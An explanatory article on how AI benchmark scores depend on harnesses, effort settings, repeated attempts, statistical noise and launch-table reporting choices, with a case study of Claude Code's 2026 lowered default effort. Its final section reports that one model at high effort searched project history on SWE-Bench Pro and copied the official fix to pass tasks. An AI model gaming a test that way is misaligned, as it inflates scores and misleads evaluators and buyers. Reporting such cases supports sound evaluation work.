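# Do AI benchmark scores predict real work? Effort settings, reporting choices and model comparisons

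## What a benchmark score measures and which settings it depends on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to bugs from real software projects and simulated customer-service calls. Developers run their models on a benchmark and publish the share of tasks each model got right. Buyers, journalists and governments use these scores to compare models, and most people who look at them want to know whether a higher-scoring model will do their own work better.

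A benchmark score describes a model run under particular settings. These include the effort setting, the harness (the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools and memory and collects its answers), the length limit, the number of attempts, the grader and the price. Changing any of these can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, one model received very different scores under two harnesses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" for this reason.

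### One coding task, from prompt to score

An example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, shows where the choices arise. The model has to fix a security flaw that lets anyone log in to a program by leaving the password field empty.

A model can fail a benchmark task because the task description leaves out a small detail. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests looked in one particular place, so a model could do the work and still fail.

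The harness comes next. A language model only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a file by itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes what the surrounding software does. It assembles a prompt from the task, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of the run so far. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result. It compresses the record when this grows long, and after some number of steps it stops the run. In the login example the model would ask to read the authentication code, ask for an edit, run the tests, look at what failed and try again. (Many papers call the harness a "scaffold".)

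The request also specifies an effort level, and the evaluator usually sets a token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one task before the harness stops the run. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, often a word or part of one, and companies bill by the token. If the budget runs out while the model is still checking its repair, the task counts as failed.

A grader, which can be a set of automated tests, another model or a person, then decides whether the answer is right. The login task has two core tests, which check that the repaired program rejects an empty password and a missing one. Anthropic's example adds optional checks, such as a code-quality rubric that a second model applies and a check that the security log records the blocked attempt. The evaluator may require a pass on every check or only a combined score above some threshold, so the same repair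 can succeed under one rule and fail under the other.

The evaluator repeats this for every task, perhaps several times, and averages the results into a single percentage. Reports usually print that percentage with only the model's name.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks independently, identifies the harness as the most influential choice in setting up a benchmark in *Why benchmarking is hard*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on a reduced version of the same benchmark. That figure is an extreme, but even 11 points is far larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers present as meaningful advances.

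Scores also depend on less visible parts of the set-up. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs by the company AI21 in which the computing resources for each task and the random seed changed the pass rate, even with the same model and harness. How an evaluator accesses the model can matter even more. Epoch AI calls the company that hosts the model the biggest source of variance in results, especially for open models, which many companies host. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. In Epoch AI's own tests, one hosting service never received the effort level, so one model performed the same at all three levels.

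Not every choice has such effects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, developers' published scores match independent runs, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the prompts it tried. Scores depend most on set-up in benchmarks where models act over many steps with tools, which are also the benchmarks that most resemble real work.

### Effort settings and defaults

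An effort setting controls how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes, with levels such as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the software sends the chosen level along with the prompt, and that the company has trained the model to behave differently at each level. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay the same. At a higher level, the model tends to read more files, run more tests and double-check more before it stops. This extra work uses more tokens, so it costs more. In Anthropic's illustration, high effort uses about seven times as many tokens as low effort for the same prompt.

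The effort level influences how many tokens a model uses but does not fix the number. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." A model at low effort still thinks about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. Hard limits are set separately and can conflict with the effort level. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model may use up its output limit on hidden reasoning and return no visible answer, in which case the customer still pays for the tokens. Such a run would ordinarily score zero on a benchmark.

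Each model has its own scale for effort settings such as "high". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or exceeds its predecessor, Opus 5, at high effort on coding and office-work tests. A chart that compares two models "both at high effort" may therefore be comparing different amounts of work.

Most users never change the effort control, so they get the default settings for effort and other options. One model can have several defaults, because companies sell it both through their own apps and through a programming interface (API) that other firms' software calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high effort on the API and medium in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding app. Claude Opus 4.7 also defaults to high on the API, but to a higher setting, xhigh, in Claude Code.

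At OpenAI, the available models and effort levels also depend on the subscription. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives medium as the default effort level for GPT-6.1 Sol in the API and says developers can raise it to max. In the ChatGPT app, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers cannot choose the Extra High level, and free users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so GPT-6's scores do not describe the model they use.

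Evaluators often want to measure the most a model can do. Anthropic advises developers to reserve the max effort setting on its Fable 5.2 model for this purpose and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, takes each model's highest score across effort levels. That is sensible for comparing models at their best, but it is the wrong score for someone who will use the default effort setting.

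### Price

Companies list prices per token, but what matters to a buyer is the cost per task, which is the total bill for a run divided by the number of tasks. A model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. For example, a model that charges $10 per million tokens and uses 400,000 tokens per task costs $4.00 per task, while one that charges $25 per million and uses 100,000 costs $2.50. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had a lower estimated cost per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher price per token.

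When models are compared on both cost and score, there is often no single best one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other. A buyer who cares only about cost and score can ignore every option off the frontier, but still has to decide how much an extra point of score is worth.

### Repeated attempts and chance

Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often make several attempts at each task. They can then report two quite different numbers: pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and mean@k, the average success rate over those attempts.

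If a model has a 60% chance of solving any given task on each independent attempt, its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Its mean@4, the average success rate over the same attempts, is still 60%. Pass@4 suits a user who can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, for instance by running tests. For a customer-service agent that must be right every time, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. With four attempts, that is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

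The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't help, and pass@4 is also 60%. A published mean of 60% is compatible with either case or anything in between.

Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. If a model scores p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its random error) is

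√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. If another model scores 62% and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points, more than three times the lead. Two models of equal ability would show a gap of two points or more in most such comparisons. An evaluator would need roughly 4,800 tasks to make a two-point lead twice its standard error.

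Comparing the models task by task reduces the uncertainty somewhat, since both face the same questions. If their results differ on only 20 of the 100 tasks, and the leader wins 11 of those to 9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.5 points. That is still more than twice the 2-point lead, so the lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

Epoch AI tested one model on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80% under different prompts and sampling settings. Scores varied by a similar amount when it repeated runs without changing anything. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each of its configurations 30 times. On a question-answering benchmark, the best prompting method beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs, so running each method once would fail to show the better one ahead about 23% of the time. Repeating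 runs reduces this noise but does not correct for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

### Three questions inside the buyer's question

"Will A do my work better?" runs together three things that need different evidence.

A benchmark score can be wrong even for the benchmark's own tasks, through chance or because the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for the first three tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. A grader can also reject a model's good work, which makes its score too low. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, makes a score too high.

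**Does the ranking hold under other settings?** A new harness or a larger budget could raise every model's score by ten points without changing their order, so large swings in scores do not by themselves make a ranking unreliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests models on websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has them reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.58), but their ranges do not overlap. Rankings therefore depend on the harness much more on some benchmarks than on others, and a buyer cannot tell from the leaderboard how stable its ranking is.

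**Does the score or the ranking predict real work?** Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results on the work it is meant to represent. A benchmark could pass on the other two counts and fail on this one because its tasks are tidier than the job. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says most benchmarks still consist of fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report.

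However, scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across fields that seem to have little in common. If that reflects some general ability, a model that leads on the published tests should tend to lead on unpublished work as well. Epoch AI also considers that the correlation may arise because companies work hard at many fields separately, to show progress in all of them at each release. In that case, a model's lead might not extend to fields the companies haven't worked on. In an extreme form of this, called "benchmaxxing", a developer pursues high scores while its model lags at the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

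Correlations among benchmarks cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires results from outside the benchmarks, such as whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's code, or whether a programmer who uses the model finishes sooner.

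## Launch scores and default settings: Claude Code's lowered default in 2026

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which most people used, from high to medium. Users complained that the product had become less capable, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the default to high. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem dated 23 April, describes what the company's tests had shown before the change and what went wrong. The models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did not change, and neither did their published benchmark scores.

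### Why Anthropic lowered the default and restored it

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. These long runs also used many tokens, which count towards a subscriber's usage limit. In the company's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much shorter waits on most tasks and avoided the occasional very long ones. Anthropic judged this a good trade and explained it to users in a message in the app.

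Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find. It added a startup notice and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thinking, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic raised the default in April, after customers said they would rather start at the higher setting and lower it for simple tasks. By the time of the postmortem, the default was xhigh for the new Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

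Most users kept medium effort, but they didn't necessarily prefer it. Some may have liked the faster answers, while others may have ignored the notices or assumed that the company had picked the best setting for them. The complaints don't show what the typical user thought either, since they came from people annoyed enough to write.

Anthropic gives no figure for "slightly lower", but even a small drop could produce many complaints. Suppose medium effort lowers the success rate by two percentage points. A programmer who gives the model 50 tasks a week would see one more failure a week on average, which is hard to notice. But 100,000 such programmers would see 100,000 more failures a week, and some would get several in a row. If the extra failures fell mostly on hard tasks, people who save the model for hard work would notice much sooner.

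### Two other faults in the same weeks

Claude Code had another problem that spring besides the lower default. The app normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that later turns include the reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a pause of more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

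The bug deleted more and more of the model's record of why it had done things as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each deletion also stopped the system from reusing input it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected.

The company took more than a week to find the cause. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, such as one a programmer left open over a long lunch. A benchmark would probably have missed it too, because a benchmark harness normally runs each task without a break.

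The other fault was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the app sends with a user's request. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

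The 3% figure calls for caution because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its number of tasks or say whether it means percent or percentage points. When many evaluations are checked, at least one is likely to show a drop of a few points by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The earlier tests are more informative, because Anthropic had good reason to look for a regression and found none in weeks of testing.

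| Change in Claude Code | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These dates limit what the case can show about effort. The lower default and the bug were both present from 26 March to 7 April, so a complaint from those days could be about either. The length limit came later, but users' reports were still hard to sort by cause. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

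The best evidence about effort comes from the three weeks before 26 March, when the lower default was the only one of the three changes in effect. Anthropic says that user reports in that period were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its postmortem doesn't include the number of complaints by date. Enough users disliked medium effort for Anthropic to abandon it, but the case cannot show how much worse the work was at medium, or whether Anthropic would have abandoned it without the bug.

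None of the three changes affected the API. An evaluator who ran Opus 4.6 through the API in February and again in early April would have had no reason to expect a different score, even though people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results.

### What launch tables report

Companies usually launch a model with a table of scores measured at or near its highest effort setting. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, which launched on 9 November 2026, compares five models on 14 benchmarks. A note under the table says the scores are for each model's "highest-available effort" unless marked otherwise. The page doesn't give Fable 5.2's default effort.

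One marked exception is FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark on which Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. The table has no Carbon score at a higher level, so a reader cannot tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from effort. Another is CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to a note, each company's scores on it come from different tasks, so the 76.3% for Anthropic's model and the 61% for OpenAI's should not be compared directly.

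Some of the scores in the Fable column also come from other models. Fable 5.2's safeguards route many questions about cybersecurity and biology to older, less capable Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong safeguards. Mythos scores only slightly higher than Fable on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks (75.3% against 74.6%). For cybersecurity and protein design, the table gives only the Mythos score, so it has no figure for the model an ordinary customer would get for that work.

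Evaluators have handled these fallback models in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and it counted the fallback answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one of which included the fallback answers. If the fallback model solved half of those tasks, counting its answers would give a score four points higher than treating every fallback as a failure.

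A third option is to leave the tasks out. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure Fable itself, but someone who pays for Fable gets the fallback's work on such tasks and would want to know how good it is.

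OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September model, has the most detailed footnotes of these pages and reports scores as "the maximum at any effort". This differs slightly from Anthropic's rule, which normally fixes the setting in advance. OpenAI picks the best result after the runs are finished, which favours lucky runs.

GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels. If it were equally good at all five, and the random error in each run had a standard deviation of two points, the best of the five scores would be about 2.3 points above the model's true level on average. In practice, more effort usually improves performance, so the highest level tends to score best even without random error, and the bias is smaller.

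The same page warns that OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through the API, where output may differ slightly from that of ChatGPT because the system prompts and tools differ. Several footnotes describe special conditions:

- On an earlier version of FrontierCode, GPT-6 Astra received extra instructions similar to those in Codex, OpenAI's coding app. They told it to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the benchmark. On the main set of tasks Astra scored 53.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so a small effect from the prompt could have decided which came first.
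- On a benchmark of recent browser vulnerabilities, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% because it kept hitting a limit of 300 turns. At similar settings it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first figure but only about three and a half times the second.
- On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI used its own harness with two changed settings.

OpenAI is also clear about repeated attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does when they don't have its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The table shows the single-attempt score.

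Even with all these notes, published scores for the same model can differ enough to change a ranking. On version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% on OpenAI's page and 68.1% on Anthropic's, which was published later. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra nine points above GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. That would place GPT-6.2 Astra one point behind Fable 5.2 if the starting score is 64.6%, but 2.5 points ahead if it is 68.1%. The higher starting score is probably right, because OpenAI calls its result a new high and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts GPT-6.2 Astra first.

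Outside testers give the clearest statements about effort for Google's Gemini 4 models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, at its highest effort level, "high", tied with GPT-6 Astra at "max" on Artificial Analysis' index. Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 27,000.

Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Artificial Analysis tested Carbon at high reasoning too. Carbon led on 15 of the 17 rows in Google's table, but only selected cybersecurity teams could use it when Google announced it on 28 October. The announcement did not include an API specification, so most buyers could not yet try the model at any setting.

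Defaults are harder to find than scores, and companies often change them between models. The technology publication Every reports that Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, defaults to high in Claude Code but to medium in Claude.ai and in Cowork, Anthropic's app for office work. Google Cloud's documentation lists high as the default thinking level for Gemini 3 models. If Google kept that default for Gemini 4, its API customers would get the tested level without changing anything. Where the table below names an older model beside a default, the default applies to that model, and the newest model's default may differ.

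| | Effort behind the scores | Default in the API | Default in the app | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest available, with exceptions on two benchmarks | High (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 4.7) | High in Claude Code, medium in Claude.ai and Cowork (Fable 5.1) | Fallback models answer some questions; Mythos 5.2 supplies the cybersecurity and protein-design scores |
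| OpenAI, GPT-6 family | Best score at any effort (GPT-6 Astra) | Medium (GPT-6.1 Sol) | The levels on offer depend on the ChatGPT plan | Special instructions, harness or limits on some benchmarks (GPT-6 Astra); nine fallback tasks missing from a rival's result (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google, Gemini 4 | High in Artificial Analysis' tests of Argon and Carbon | High (Gemini 3); undisclosed for Carbon at launch | No general access to Carbon at launch | Google's Carbon table appeared before a public release |

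### The case for top settings and the users' objection

Developers report top settings because they want to show what a model can do. OpenAI says it removed a six-hour time limit from one cybersecurity benchmark to "better assess their full cyber capabilities". Testing at the highest setting is clearly right for judging danger, since an attacker can choose that setting and wait. It also makes sense for a buyer with a few very hard problems and a large budget. A score at the default setting would partly reflect a commercial decision about speed and cost, which the company can reverse in a day, as Anthropic did in April.

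Companies sometimes publish scores at lower effort settings too. According to claudefa.st, a third-party guide to Claude, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with four charts that plot each model's score against its cost, from low effort to max. Only the comparison table was limited to each model's best published setting, so readers could use the charts to find scores at settings much closer to everyday use.

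The users object that most of them work at the default effort level, where Anthropic itself advises Claude Code users to start. Effort level can make a noticeable difference to scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra gets 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index at max effort and 52 at medium.

The differences in time and money can be much larger, and few people would pay for the max setting in routine work. In the tests for Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. For *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort levels. The drawing cost about 89 cents at max and 12 cents at high.

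Both sides have a point, and a table with two columns would address most of each side's concerns. One column would give the score at the highest setting and the other the score at the default, with the app or API named. The developer would have to run the benchmark twice, which is cheap compared with training the model. However, the default column would go out of date whenever the company changed the default.

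A second column would not capture every user complaint. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models ran into unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries, despite record benchmark scores. The same testers praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them. The testers' reports are anecdotes about a version that may no longer exist. But their main complaint was inconsistency, and a model that alternates between excellent and useless work can still have a high average score.

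### Earlier disputes over launch charts

The footnotes of 2026 are long partly to prevent confusion about how scores were produced. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 3 models with a chart that put two versions ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Grok 3's top score of 93.3% relied on cons@64 ("consensus at 64"), a method in which the model answers each question 64 times and the evaluator takes the most common answer.

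Voting like this can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will usually fail, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts. Unlike pass@64, voting doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so a user could apply it in practice, though it costs about 64 times as much as a single attempt.

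OpenAI employees objected that xAI's chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same voting method. On the first attempt alone, both versions of Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. The objection was sound regardless of OpenAI's earlier charts, because comparing one model's score from 64 attempts with its rival's score from one doesn't show which is better at mathematics.

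The dispute over OpenAI's o3 was about whether customers received the model that OpenAI had tested. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested o3 when it was released in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems (180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before the announcement, said the released version was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had not invented its figure, and its December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's. But the 25% got most of the publicity, and customers could not buy the system that had achieved it.

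OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had already caused an argument in January 2025. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until the o3 announcement. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding some for independent checks. These measures made contamination less likely, but outsiders had no way to verify that OpenAI was keeping the agreement.

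*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) found that reasoning scores can shift with details of the test setup that are less visible than 64 attempts or an unreleased model. It tested open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Scores changed substantially with the random seed, the dataset version, the position of the instructions in the prompt and the order of multiple-choice options. The study also found it hard to reliably reproduce the improvements that other developers had announced after fine-tuning the same models.

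This is unsurprising because the tests are small. A year's AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and at a score of 70% the standard error of a single run is about 8.4 points. A developer who tried several seeds and published only the best score could report a gain of several points for a model that had not improved.

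## Eight models tested at every effort level

Anthropic gave no figures for how much worse Claude Code's work became when it lowered the default effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at almost every effort level each model offers. Scores usually rose with effort, but on one benchmark much of the rise came from models looking up the answer. On easy tasks, the extra effort cost several times as much and didn't raise scores.

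### How the study worked

The study used four benchmarks. In two of them, the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions, models give a single answer to each question. In the other two, models act over many steps. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that involve repairing real software projects. To save money, the study used only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 projects, but it still cost about $14,000 in total.

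The models are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and benchmark, the authors kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only the effort setting. They left out the max setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it was too expensive, so their highest tested level is xhigh.

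The study ran each AIME problem ten times and each GPQA question four times at every effort level, but resource limits allowed only one run per level of each Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro task.

On average, more effort helped. Luna's AIME score rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. On Terminal-Bench, six of the seven models with a low setting scored higher at their top level than at low. Kimi K3 was the exception, scoring 77.5% at low and 73.0% at max.

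### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model at higher effort solves every task it solved at lower effort, plus some more, by comparing the sets of solved tasks. If A is the set a model solves at one level and B the set it solves at a higher level, the "regression set" is A \ B, the tasks it solved at the lower level and failed at the higher one.

Regression sets appeared in almost every comparison. When Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. A rising total can also hide losses. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium than at low, gaining 21 and losing five.

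However, a regression set would also appear if a model ran twice at the same level. Suppose Sol has an even chance of solving 26 of the 89 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs at one setting would then differ on 13 tasks on average, with about as many losses as gains. Sol's actual results at high and xhigh also differed on 13 tasks. If each difference was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen about 58% of the time. The result is very weak evidence that xhigh is worse than high for Sol.

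Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in repeated runs published by the makers of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. The data covered five of the eight models, with four runs per task at each effort level. The researchers counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven when effort rose from high to xhigh.

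Making four attempts reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. A model that solves a task 40% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in one set of four attempts and never in the next. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occur about as often as chance would produce, and describe them as "observed reversals" rather than proof that effort does harm.

Two limits in the set-up may also have lowered success rates at the higher effort levels. Terminal-Bench stops a run when the task's time is up, and on SWE-Bench Pro a repair that passes the tests counts as a failure if the run cost more than $5. Longer and more expensive runs are more likely to hit these limits.

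Running a task once at the top effort setting does not guarantee a result as good as a lower setting would have given, but the study does not show that the top setting makes failure more likely.

### What extra effort costs on easy tasks

The cost results are much firmer. The measure of waste includes only tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the outcome. From low to xhigh, the average cost of such a task on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5 times for Sol and 3 times for Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. In the most extreme case, a model's mean cost reached 42 times its cost at the lowest effort.

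Longer reasoning explains only part of this. With every call to the model, the harness sends the record of the run so far, so later calls process more text than earlier ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. If each call adds one unit of text, n calls process n(n + 1)/2 units in total, so 15 calls process 120 units and 28 process 406, or 3.4 times as many. Sol's input charges rose by a similar factor, about 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

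*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that models took more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench Verified. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the number of turns hardly changed, and the models reasoned more between actions.

The growing record also explains how turning reasoning off can cost more. At none, a model generates no reasoning tokens, but it may need many more actions to solve the same task. On tasks it solved at every level, Luna averaged 5.4 calls at low and 21.5 at none. Its input cost rose from about a fifth of a cent per task at low to 2.6 cents at none. This increase far outweighed the saving on reasoning, so the total cost per task was 4.6 times as high at none as at low.

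In the DeepSWE runs, the average cost of tasks that a model solved at every level also rose with each step up in effort, for all five models. But these tasks are easy by definition, and Luna solved only four of the 113 DeepSWE tasks at every level. A buyer with work as hard as DeepSWE's would therefore have few chances to save money by choosing low effort.

But the buyer rarely knows which tasks are easy. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a user whose task succeeds at xhigh doesn't know whether low would have been enough.

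Five of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with Together AI, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to open-weight models, including those it served in the study. It charges by the token, so it gains little by advising customers to use fewer, though it could gain by making its rivals' most expensive settings look wasteful. The results do not seem slanted that way, since open-weight models show the same waste and the study's code is public.

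### Copied answers on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from real projects whose maintainers have already fixed the bugs. In the original version of the benchmark, the model's copy of the project can still contain the later history, including the official fix. An agent can find that fix with an ordinary command for listing past changes.

Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. On one Open Library task, for example, its runs with reasoning off and at xhigh both count as solved. With reasoning off, Sol used the bug report to repair the faulty code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own file and checked that the two matched exactly. The xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

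Sun and colleagues then built a corrected version that removes the history and blocks most internet access. Sol's score at xhigh effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, while its score at low effort barely changed. The table gives each model's score at its lowest and highest reasoning levels.

| Model | Original version, lowest → highest effort | Corrected version, lowest → highest effort |
|---|---|---|
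| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

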